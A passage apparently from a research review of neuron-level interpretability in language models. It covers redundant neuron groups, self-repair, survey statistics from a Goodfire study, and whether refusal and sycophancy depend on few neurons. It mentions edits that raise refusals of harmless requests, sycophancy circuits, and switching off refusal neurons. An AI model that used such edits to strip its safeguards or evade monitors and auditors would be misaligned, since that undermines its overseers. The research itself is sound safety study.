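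With only four possible inputs, an incorrect explanation can easily pass the tests. The prompts that a language model receives are far more varied and would rule out more explanations. But a language model also has vastly more parts that could make up a candidate circuit, and nobody can test every candidate. Even if a circuit for sycophancy passes every test, other circuits that nobody has looked for may pass them too.

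### Why uniqueness may not matter for control

A developer who only wants to change a behaviour can reasonably ignore most of these objections, because changing one part of a network can work even if changing a different part would work too. Eswar and colleagues take this position. They claim that their rows are sufficient to produce refusal and that random rows are not, but they don't claim that their rows are necessary or unique. Méloux and colleagues likewise discuss accepting any explanation that allows accurate predictions or useful interventions.

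This is a good reply, and several workable sets may even help, because a developer can choose the one with the fewest side effects. Side effects then become the main test, and they were large in the refusal experiment. Accuracy on school maths problems fell by 22 to 34 percentage points after the edits for hate and crime. Refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88% on a set of harmless requests that sound harmful.

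A monitor can also use any one of several interchangeable neurons, as long as they stay interchangeable. Two neurons that rise and fall together on trivia may behave differently on legal questions, which could be one reason the hallucination classifiers transferred poorly. Being able to use any one of them doesn't help an auditor, who also has to rule out every substitute.

### When removing a part changes nothing

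Substitutes also make it hard to interpret an experiment in which removing a part has little or no effect. Suppose an attention head adds 10 points to an answer's score. When a researcher removes the head, later layers receive a different signal and add 7 more points than before. The score falls by only 3, so the head looks unimportant even though it added 10 points in the intact model.

Later parts of a network can compensate when an earlier part is removed, which researchers call self-repair or the Hydra effect. The backup heads that Heimersheim and Nanda describe are an example. If later layers fully compensated for a removed head, the head would appear to do nothing. To detect self-repair, a researcher can compare a part's direct contribution with the total effect of removing it, and check whether later parts change their output.

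The lack of effect in Vaddi and Vaddi's study is therefore ambiguous. They suggest that many other neurons also produce false answers, so removing a few makes no difference. The result is equally consistent with the removed neurons being active during false answers without causing them.

Parts can also make up for the loss of one another without any response from later layers, when several of them promote the same output and their combined effect is stronger than necessary. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a clear case in Llama-3.1-8B.

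The researchers found six neurons, in six different layers from 2 to 14, that make the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". With these neurons removed, the model continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential". The researchers measured the change with KL divergence, which is 0 when the next-token probabilities stay the same and grows the more they change. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99.

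They also did the reverse, switching off all 86,016 MLP neurons in the same six layers except these six and four others that matter for many kinds of text. The median change was only 0.053. They then tried every combination of the six on 100 prompts.

| Which of the six neurons remain | Average change in the prediction |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
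| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 can produce most of the effect alone, but removing it from the full set makes almost no difference. A researcher who removed one neuron at a time would have dismissed all six, even though the group is necessary. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, meaning that the neurons contribute unequally to the same outcome and several combinations of them are enough to produce it.

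Other groups are less robust. In a group that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the change from 0.05 to 7.37.

### How common small neuron groups are

Shilov and colleagues found the "an" group by searching for small groups of neurons without choosing the behaviours in advance. For each of ten million prompts, they recorded the five neurons in each layer with the greatest estimated influence on the next token. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than chance would predict, and split the resulting network of links into groups.

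They then tested groups of up to 128 neurons on millions of new prompts. To explain the contribution of one or more layers, a group had to pass three tests:

- Removing the group from those layers changes the prediction substantially.
- Removing nearly all the MLP neurons in those layers does so too, which shows that the layers matter.
- Keeping only the group and a few generally important neurons in those layers largely preserves the prediction.

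| Requirement | Share of new prompts |
|---|---|
| At least one layer explained | 10.3% |
| At least four layers explained by one group | 8.7% |
| At least twelve layers explained by one group | 3.3% |
| At least one layer explained by a group of 16 neurons or fewer | 6.7% |

Some of this is chance. A smaller version of the survey swapped neurons between groups while keeping each group's size and layers the same. The shuffled groups still explained at least one layer on 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. The remaining difference, about seven percentage points, depends on which neurons are grouped together.

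Even a group that passes in twelve layers "explains" only part of the computation, because the attention heads and all the other layers keep working normally. But the survey probably missed some groups, because it examined only the last token of each prompt and used an approximate measure of influence.

Most of the groups do simple things. Of the groups the researchers classified, 42% complete common phrases and 20% suppress particular words. Only 3% handle grammar, but these cover 15% of the explained prompts.

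Arora and colleagues found that neuron circuits were as sparse as feature circuits on a grammatical task. About 200 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B matched verbs to their subjects almost as well as the full model. The researchers argue that neurons looked worse than features in earlier comparisons partly because those studies counted the numbers in an MLP's output instead of the neurons inside it. Counting the neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The connections between neurons were less sparse, and recovering more than 80% of the behaviour took about 100,000 of them.

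They also found that when the model was asked about state capitals, changing the activity of one neuron in layer 23 made it name the state instead of the capital in most cases. A single neuron can therefore have a large effect on harmless behaviour too.

### Whether harmful behaviours are unusually sparse

The sizes reported so far don't separate harmful behaviours, or the safeguards against them, from ordinary ones.

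| Behaviour | Model | Neurons | Share of MLP neurons | What the set does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a vowel after "an" | Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 0.001% | Necessary, and sufficient within six layers |
| Giving false answers to trivia | Llama-3.1-8B | About 9 | 0.002% | Predicts the behaviour |
| Opening a refusal | Qwen3-4B | 50 | 0.014% | Close to necessary and sufficient |
| Matching verbs to subjects | Llama-3.1-8B | About 200 | 0.04% | Sufficient when other neurons stay at their average |

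The numbers aren't strictly comparable because each study used its own selection rule and standard of success. The method alone can make a large difference. For refusal, the share ranges from this 0.014% to the 0.79% of neurons that SafeSeek switched off in a Llama model. That gap is wider than the one between the harmful and harmless rows of the table.

Two earlier results suggest that harmful behaviour and refusal might be more concentrated than average. Orgad and colleagues could separate harmful generation from other abilities but couldn't do the same for trivia knowledge. Liu and colleagues found neurons with a causal effect for refusal and sycophancy, but none for six harmless behaviours, including factual recall. However, Arora and colleagues found a small set of neurons for one kind of factual recall, using a different method and model. Liu and colleagues may therefore have found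 no causal neurons for the harmless behaviours more because of how they searched than because of the behaviours themselves.

Shilov and colleagues speculate that training dedicates a small group of neurons to computations that occur often and need an exact result, because this would reduce interference from other functions. A stock refusal fits that description, but the substance of a harmful answer doesn't because it varies with every request. If they are right, the opening of a refusal should depend on few neurons and harmful generation on many more, but nobody has tested this.

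The evidence lacks a direct comparison of harmful and harmless behaviours within one model, using the same kind of part, selection rule and test for both. The behaviours would also need to be similar in other respects, such as how often they occur in training and how long the answers are. Suitable pairs could include writing a fraudulent email and writing an ordinary sales email, or agreeing with a user who is wrong and agreeing with one who is right.

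The Goodfire survey is a starting point, but its prompts came mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, and none of its additional prompt sets targeted harmful behaviour. It also tested only next-token predictions, not whole answers.
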